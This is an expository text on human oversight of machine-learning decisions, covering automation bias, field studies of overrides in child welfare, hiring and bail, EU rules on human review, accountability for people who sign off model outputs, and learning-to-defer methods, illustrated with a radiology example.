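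Sometimes the people doing the work would dispute a project's purpose if asked. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* describes a model its author considered building to keep graphic posts about mental health away from content moderators. The plan was based on the assumption that seeing such posts was the problem to solve. Moderators may also face unsafe working conditions and psychological trauma, which a model can't fix without changes to pay and company structure. According to the article, projects often don't ask the people involved what a solution would look like.

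### When "collaboration" is only a name

Sceptics can point out that in much of what developers call collaboration, a model gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it. A system that accepts written comments isn't necessarily better if nobody has to read them. In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues wrote that users could usually only mark a prediction as wrong or supply the right one.

The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. It lists many ways to turn an expert's views into a change in a model, but many of the works it cites don't explicitly involve an expert. Chen and colleagues also note that when methods change a dataset in response to general advice, researchers don't usually get that advice from non-technical experts. The existence of these methods is therefore weak evidence that doctors or lawyers are using them to work as partners.

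Partnership also has drawbacks. General feedback may require workshops or focus groups, and doctors and lawyers have little time for either. Experts' advice can conflict just as labels do, and without a rule for combining it, the few radiologists with time to take part may end up shaping the model for the whole department. Amershi and colleagues add that giving people more control doesn't automatically produce a better system.

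Plain labelling is enough when the question is settled, the categories are clear and a random test set would reveal most mistakes. For example, a hospital doesn't need to hold a workshop with labellers to have them mark whether each X-ray shows a chest or a hand, provided someone has already decided that the distinction is worth marking.

A partner can challenge that decision. Suppose the radiologist points out that patients with pneumonia wait because no doctor is available at night to treat them, and that flagging their films sooner won't help. Her objection doesn't call for a change to the dataset, the loss or the set of possible models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an expert may advise against using any model and that teams must take this seriously, but they leave the case out of their scheme. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* starts with it,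 advising teams to ask whether machine learning is the right approach and to let communities refuse it. The radiologist's objection would count only if the hospital gave someone who hears it the power to cancel the project and spend the money on a night doctor.

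## Does a person with the final say correct the model's errors?

A radiologist who signs reports usually can't cancel the project, but she can accept, change or ignore the model's output on each film she reads. If the software shows the output when she opens the film, she examines the lung knowing what the model found. She has an independent view to compare with the output only if the software hides it until she has entered her own reading.

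The radiologist can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should have prevented it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the radiologist overlooks a tumour because the model didn't flag it. In a commission error, she reports pneumonia because the model flagged it, although the film shows only a skin fold. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, or undue distrust. People who have seen a model make mistakes may ignore it even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

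### Why the number of overrides says little

A hospital might take frequent overrides as a sign that its radiologists are checking the model properly. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 films, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. The model labels each film "pneumonia" or "clear", so every override either corrects an error or creates one.

| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 100 | 100 |
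| Wrong outputs corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs made wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Errors in the final reports | 40 | 180 |

Dr A and Dr B both override the model on 10 per cent of films. Dr A removes more than half of the model's errors, but Dr B nearly doubles them, as would overriding the same number of films at random. A colleague who accepted every output would leave 100 errors, fewer than Dr B does.

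The European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A hospital often can't measure that impact because it doesn't know which outputs were wrong.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether oversight prevents it in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

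The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The generic models were about 91 per cent accurate and the fair ones 84.5 per cent. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test set.

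Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 to work alone, 474 to see a fair model's recommendations and 477 to see a generic model's. Both groups with a model also saw how it graded each characteristic. The researchers warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair model's users that relying on it would prevent discrimination. All participants earned a few euros, depending on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

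Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but people with a model earned no more than people without one.

The models still influenced which applicants succeeded. People working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

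Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they rarely followed the advice. But a discriminatory model can do harm even if it has little influence on any single choice, because a small push in the same direction across thousands of applications is enough to change who gets hired. The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their measurements only partly support this, because personal preferences had about the same influence on choices in all three groups.

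In later interviews and small workshops, thirteen participants replayed some of the choices and explained their reasoning. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. If fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities better than a model, and they doubted a model could grade an interview. They wanted to know how past decisions had turned out and asked for guidance on when to override the model.

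These views came from volunteers and may not be typical, but they suggest one reason the warning had so little effect. The experiment paid people to pick strong performers, and the discriminatory model was the more accurate one. So participants had no financial reason to correct its discrimination.

### Overrides at work

**Child welfare.** In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family to the child-protection hotline workers who decide which calls the county investigates. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the case was labelled "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

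A technical fault then made the software read some database entries as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Workers investigated about 45 per cent of cases in both periods, but among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, so they had not ignored the tool.

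They also resisted many of the faulty scores:

- They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57 per cent of those that had it only because of the fault.
- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the others.
- Among the investigated cases in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15 per cent of the others.

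This is good evidence that trained people can notice a model's errors in real work. It is limited because the "correct" score is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and may itself misjudge a family. Workers were also much better at catching scores that were too low than too high. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in cases where overriding required a supervisor's approval.

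**Hiring.** In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they liked. Staff turnover was a serious problem, with the median worker leaving after 99 days. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

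The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a higher rating. The exception rate was this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants. Across 445 managers, job tenures were 6 to 7 per cent shorter when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired later, so the researchers could compare tenures more directly. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red applicant did.

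The managers may have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more, but exceptions didn't improve output per hour where the firms measured it. A bigger weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant had declined an offer, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely. The study wasn't an experiment, and the managers who made many exceptions may have differed from the others in other ways.

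**Bail.** *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent.

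The law in that city tells judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge *j* with the algorithm at the same rate of release:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M*ⱼ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20 per cent) miss court or are rearrested. If 14 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants (17.5 per cent) would have done so, the judge's overrides raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

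Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the results of judges who released nearly everyone with a given score to estimate what would happen if everyone with that score went free.

They estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, for similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. As with Dr A and Dr B, a court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides.

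Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

Random assignment makes this the strongest of the four designs for testing whether giving judges a score changes the quality of their decisions. It is less informative about individual overrides, because good and bad ones could have cancelled out. A small effect could also have gone unnoticed, because with two equal groups and an outcome that occurs in 30 per cent of cases, chance can easily produce a gap of about four percentage points.

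A further analysis of the trial found that the score alone misclassified more people than judges alone did, and recommended cash bail more often than necessary. Judges in the trial might therefore have made worse decisions if they had followed the score more closely, whereas most judges in Angelova and colleagues' city would have made better ones.

### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the models differed in quality. If a model is better than the person, most overrides will do harm unless the person can pick out the cases in which it is wrong. Information that the model lacks can help with this, and the studies differed in how much of it people had:

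| Setting | What people had that the model did not use |
|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Nothing with the generic model; only gender and nationality with the fair one |
| Child welfare | The telephone call, and records without the false zeros |
| Hiring | Interviews and CVs |
| Bail | Details of the charges, the defendant's address, and officials' notes on matters such as mental illness |

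The hotline workers had unusually useful private information because they could look up the correct values of the inputs the software had got wrong. Most of them had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether workers hired later would do as well.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts, leaving out whatever else had influenced them on the day. It did better than the weaker judges and worse than the best ones, which suggests that the weaker judges were mostly reacting to noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious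 violent crime. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems.

**Workload** probably matters too. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on a machine. The hotline workers had time to inspect a family's records, while the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. None of the four field studies varied the workload, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

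**Feedback** can show people which of their overrides were mistakes. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they had hired, so they had little chance to see how their exceptions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they got immediate feedback on each answer. People in similar studies without feedback were considerably less accurate. Courts rarely offer such feedback, and there is no outcome to report when a defendant is detained.

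Personal **stakes** can make a decision-maker more or less likely to correct a model's errors. Earlier studies found that people who must answer to others for their decisions show less automation bias. But following a recommendation can also protect the decision-maker. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. She suggests that these recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes, a protection judges lack when they release someone against the algorithm's advice.

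People also need to be able to **see the error**. A radiologist can look at a lung and find that the flagged shadow is a skin fold, but a judge can't tell by looking at a defendant whether he will come to court next month. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, in cockpits and hospitals, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, but that offers little reassurance about radiologists, who can spot errors more easily than judges but may also be more inclined to stop looking for them.

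People do not always correct errors they can see. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the screen showed a plus or minus beside an applicant's gender, so participants could see the discrimination in every pair.

### Which remedies work?

A hospital could require a radiologist to enter her own reading before the software shows her the model's. This would help her notice disagreements and leave a record of her first reading, the model's output and her final decision. The hospital could count how often she abandoned a correct reading for a wrong output, and how often she kept a wrong reading when the model was right. But she might also become attached to her first answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite three studies of measures, including this one, to prevent people from relying on a model too much or too little, and describe the results as mixed.

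Having people record their own judgement before they see the model's output also takes time. The Chicago radiologist who checks a model's draft reports would lose much of the time he saves if he had to write down his own findings before seeing the draft. A hospital could reduce the extra work by hiding the output on only a random share of films, but this would give no extra protection against errors on the rest.

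**Prompts and warnings.** Software can interrupt people to make them think before they accept an output. Asking for a first judgement is one such prompt, and its results are mixed. The Joint Research Centre experiment included milder versions. Participants stated which characteristics mattered to them before they saw any applicants, and those with the generic model read the warning about discrimination. That group followed the generic model's advice as readily as others followed the fair model's, so a general warning at the start isn't sufficient. Everyone with a model received a message of some kind, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without a message. A question about each case, such as "What on this film supports the flag?", might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

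Explanations don't always help people catch a model's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. The hotline tool displayed only a score. If it had also displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros. But they might equally have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, where they could find the correct values. An explanation is more likely to help if it prompts the radiologist to check the film again than if she uses it as a substitute for checking.

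The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends setting clearer rules on when to override the model and giving people data on their own performance. Both measures fit what the interviewees asked for, but the experiment didn't test either.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could restrict managers who make many exceptions, but warn that this might demoralise them and waste the knowledge of well-informed managers. Such limits are also hard to aim at the right people. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did. A uniform cap on overrides would have restrained the best judges too.

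A hospital that reviews only the cases where a radiologist overrode the model will never find the errors that the two share. If they agree on 9,500 of 10,000 films and are both wrong on 1 per cent of those, the review will miss 95 errors. To estimate how common such errors are, the hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the agreed films without seeing either answer. This would still miss most of the errors, and could easily miss a rare kind altogether.

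The case for such audits rests on this arithmetic, since neither the Joint Research Centre experiment nor the field studies tested them. Engineers can also run an easier check alongside the audits by regularly recalculating a sample of scores from the original records and comparing them with the scores shown on screen. In Allegheny County, this would have exposed the false zeros even if the hotline workers had accepted every score.

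## Who is answerable when a person signs off a model's decision?

When a radiologist signs a report that relies on a model, her name is on it even if she had no real chance of noticing the model's mistake. European law requires human involvement in many decisions of this kind. Critics argue that such rules can protect a faulty system and the organisation that uses it, because the person who signed takes the blame.

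### What European law asks of the person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the people affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

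The word "solely" matters because an organisation might hope to escape the rule by having an employee approve each output. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

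The ruling leaves open how far a doctor can rely on a model before the decision counts as automated. If a hospital let software clear films that no radiologist saw, those decisions would come close to the plain meaning of "solely automated". Decisions are harder to classify when radiologists sign nearly every draft unchanged. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which disclaims any legal interpretation, recommends as a precaution that organisations treat a system as though it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

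The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the stated aim of human oversight in Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than to protect human autonomy. Under that article, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
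- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU kept the duty to ensure competence in this year's amendments but softened a broader duty to make staff literate in AI. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

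These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, days before they would have taken effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
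| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

A chest X-ray model would normally fall into the second group, but it might be exempt from some of the duties. If it is on the market before August 2028, the rules will cover it only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported that EU legislators also agreed in May 2026 on a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already imposes similar ones.

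The Act also doesn't directly regulate liability, as Corrêa and colleagues note. It lists what the radiologist must be able to do, but other laws determine whether she, the hospital or the manufacturer must compensate a patient who is harmed.

### The case against relying on an overseer

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, a government agency can still adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and can avoid responsibility when the reviewer doesn't. Oversight policies then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", he wrote in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote.

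Australia's Robodebt scheme fits this description. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper check, partly because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

People can sometimes catch a model's mistakes, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did with many faulty scores. But the danger Green describes exists whenever an organisation can claim credit for a review without testing whether it works.

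Madeleine Elish calls the human operator nearest to a failure a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in her comparison the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

In 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had failed at her job, but US accident investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was paying attention. Blaming only her would have left the next driver with the same monotonous job and weak safeguards.

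Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. They argue that the word "loop" misleads because it has two meanings. People who ask a colleague to keep them in the loop expect information but don't normally expect to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends back instructions that change what the machine does. A radiologist who receives a copy of the model's results is in the loop only in the first sense, but a patient who reads the hospital's website may assume that the radiologist can also change what the system does.

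Companies have also had a legal reason to claim that a person is involved. According to Wilson and colleagues, a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. This is useful for testing particular claims, but their paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is.

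### What a named person can still do

A radiologist's review can be useful even if it doesn't make reports more accurate on average. A patient can ask her for reasons and tell her things the film doesn't show. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns of an undiagnosed disability or trouble at home, which a rigid grading system would ignore. Unlike an AI system, a person can also be liable for compensation. And if the radiologist notices a pattern of errors and has the power to suspend the model, she can prevent harm to later patients.

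Corrêa and colleagues see an advantage in oversight because it makes a particular person easier to hold liable. Elish's warning is a problem for this argument, because the threat of liability can improve that person's decisions only if they are able to act differently. If they aren't, liability gives the hospital someone to blame and less reason to repair the system.

The argument from appeals is stronger, partly because the person who hears an appeal needn't be the one who signed. A second radiologist can spend half an hour on a disputed film even if the first spent seconds on it. However, appeals can correct only the errors that patients can suspect. A patient wrongly reported to have pneumonia may object that he feels well, but one with a missed tumour may have no reason to complain until it has grown.

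Giving reasons also requires some independent judgement. A radiologist who accepted a draft without forming her own view can only repeat what the model wrote.

### What makes the final say real

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for oversight that separates monitoring from intervening. To monitor a system, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical in the circumstances. They developed the framework at a research seminar and applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed some unclear responsibilities, but it can't show that the framework reduces harm.

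Their list and a similar one in the EDPS paper suggest that whether a person really has the final say depends on authority, time, information, competence and a record of what happens after an override.

Managers can prevent staff from using their formal authority to override a model. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

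The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement she has to make. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. Overriding the model also takes time, because the reviewer may have to look up records and explain her decision.

A reviewer who sees only the model's answer has nothing to check it against. A radiologist checking a model's answer needs the film, earlier films of the same patient, and a list of conditions in which the model is known to fail.

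A competent reviewer knows how the system goes wrong as well as how to read a lung image. In one study that the EDPS describes, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of their experience. The EDPS recommends showing trainees examples of the system's failures, which earlier research found can reduce automation bias.

Airports use software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could plant films with known answers in the same way, as long as the results never entered a patient's record. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise that oversight requires, so initial training isn't enough.

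### Eight tutors who couldn't see their effect

A workplace study shows most clearly why a record is needed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each week the tutors had to review at least five of its conversations and comment on its behaviour. Their comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes.

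In week nine, the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' recurring comments. They also gave the tutors new tools for choosing conversations, discussing them with one another and messaging students.

The tutors generally had enough freedom and found the workload manageable, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their comments changed anything. After the changes, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery, but in the final workshop all eight still raised doubts about their impact. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a lack of connection between what overseers do and how the system behaves.

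The study covered only eight tutors in a low-stakes job, so it is weak evidence about hospitals, and it didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. It does show that people with authority and enough time can still doubt that their work matters.

A radiologist can see that her override has changed the report. To learn more, she would need a record of what the model found, what she changed and why, who reviewed the change, and what happened to the model and the patient afterwards. In Gaube and colleagues' example, clinical safety officers look for patterns in radiologists' overrides, and a clinical lead can suspend the model for the affected conditions.

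### Thirty seconds per film

Suppose the hospital gives its radiologist 30 seconds to check the model's draft for each film, or 120 films an hour. That pace is plausible, since the Chicago radiologist who checks AI drafts takes about 45 seconds.

If 5 per cent of the drafts need an override and each override takes three minutes, she spends 18 minutes of every hour on six films and has about 22 seconds for each of the other 114. Every error she corrects leaves her less time to find the next one, and the easiest way to catch up is to accept a doubtful draft.

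In a workshop exercise for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), university experts had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The 30-second limit affects the other conditions too:

| Condition | With 30 seconds per film | What the hospital could change |
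|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can edit any draft, but has to explain to her manager why she is behind | Stop counting time spent on overrides against her |
| Time | Difficult films get the same limit as easy ones | Remove the limit for individual films and staff for a slower average |
| Information | Earlier films are available, but opening them takes too long | Display the previous film beside the new one |
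| Competence | She can read a lung, but nobody has shown her how the model fails | Train her on films that it got wrong |
| Record | Her change corrects one report and goes no further | Send overrides to a safety officer who reports back to her |

Until the hospital makes such changes, her signature is weak evidence that anyone has checked the draft. Faas and colleagues, drawing on Baum and Laux, say that a reviewer who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

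This doesn't excuse every mistake. If she signs a draft that misses a large pneumonia she could have seen in five seconds, she is fairly answerable for it. But if she misses a faint tumour that would have taken two minutes to find, much of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set the limit. The manufacturer should answer for a fault in the model that proper testing would have revealed. A court might divide the blame differently. It would need to know who was aware of the problem, so the record should include any warning the radiologist gave the hospital that 30 seconds is too short, alongside her overrides.

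## How can a system choose which cases go to a person?

A hospital could give its radiologist more than 30 seconds per film by sending her fewer films. The model would report the rest on its own, so the hospital needs a rule for choosing which films she sees. In active learning, software also picks the cases a person sees, but that person's answers are used to train the model, while the radiologist's go into a patient's report.

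### From abstaining to deferring

The oldest approach is for the model to abstain when it is unsure. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this approach, called rejection learning, to Chow's work in 1970. If each abstention carries a penalty of *c*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. With a penalty of 0.2, it would answer a film with a 0.95 chance of being right and refer films at 0.70 and 0.60 to a person. *Selective prediction* is similar, but the hospital limits the share of films the model may refer instead of setting a penalty.

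Neither version accounts for how well the person who receives the film can read it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a form without pigment. A model that abstains when uncertain would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

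In *learning to defer*, the system therefore also estimates how likely the person is to be right about each case. Madras and colleagues proved that abstaining is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case, as an oracle would. The system defers on case *x* when

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - c \;>\; P(\text{model right} \mid x)$$

A cost of 0.05 means that the hospital will interrupt the radiologist only if she is more than five percentage points likelier to be right than the model. Take three films:

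| Film | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Radiologist's chance minus cost | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Model |
| E | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Radiologist |
| F | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Model |

A model with an abstention penalty of 0.2 would have abstained on film F. The deferral rule leaves the film to the model because the radiologist would hardly do better, even though the model misreads four in ten such films. The rule picks the better of the two readers without checking whether either is good enough. A hospital would probably want another scan for film F, and would have to add that to the rule as a third option.

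The rule as written also gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight. In Mozannar and Sontag's general version, the weight of an error can depend on the case and on the answer given.

### How to train a system to defer

For each training film, the hospital needs the image, the correct answer and the radiologist's own answer. Madras and colleagues treat the person as fixed, because the developers can change only the model. Their system has one output for the diagnosis and another for the decision to pass the film on, and training makes this total small:

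$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + s_i\,\ell\big(y_i, h_i\big)\Big]$$

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if the system passes film *i* to the radiologist and 0 if it keeps it, *yᵢ* is the correct answer, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction, *hᵢ* is the radiologist's answer, and ℓ is the loss. The total includes the model's errors on the films the system keeps and the radiologist's errors on the films it passes on.

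Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the list of labels. A model that chooses between "pneumonia" and "clear" gets a third output, and the loss for one film is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where *p_y* is the output for the correct label and *m* is the radiologist's answer. The term 𝟙[*m* = *y*] is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the model can reduce its loss only by learning the correct label. When she was right, it can also do so by raising its "defer" output.

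With enough data and a flexible enough model, this loss provably leads to the deferral rule with no cost of asking. For film E, the ideal outputs are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.85, each divided by their sum of 1.85. That gives 0.38 for the model's preferred label, 0.16 for the other label and 0.46 for "defer". Because "defer" has the highest output, the film goes to the radiologist. Film F would also go to her, with 0.38 for "defer" and 0.37 for the model's preferred label, unless the hospital built the cost of asking into the loss.

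A simpler method trains the diagnostic model alone, trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares the two models' confidence to decide who handles each case. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method reached 70 per cent accuracy and the simpler one 62 per cent. In another test, which drew the person's answers from crowdworkers' labels, the combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time and the person alone 95.2 per cent, but the system passed nearly half of the images to the person.

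Their version of Madras and colleagues' method never deferred on the photographs. The model had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so it appeared to need no help, while the person's error rate stayed the same. The newer guarantees also have gaps. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several well-known loss functions can fail to find a perfect division of cases even when the chosen type of model could represent one.

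### Why the better partner may be the worse model

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, instead trained models to maximize the accuracy of the team of person and model, which meant concentrating on cases that people find difficult. In tests on scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, these teams outperformed both the people and the models working alone.

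A model trained this way can be less accurate by itself. Suppose the hospital has 600 standard films, on which its radiologist is 98 per cent accurate, and 400 bedside films, on which she is 70 per cent accurate. It can train either of two models:

| | General model | Complementary model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on standard films | 85% | 60% |
| Accuracy on bedside films | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 74% |
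| Accuracy when the radiologist reads the standard films | 92.8% | 96.8% |

The complementary model uses none of its capacity on films that it will never report, so a hospital that chose between the two models by accuracy alone would buy the wrong one. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarising work by Wilder and colleagues, explains that this focus matters most when a model has limited capacity and will make some errors anyway.

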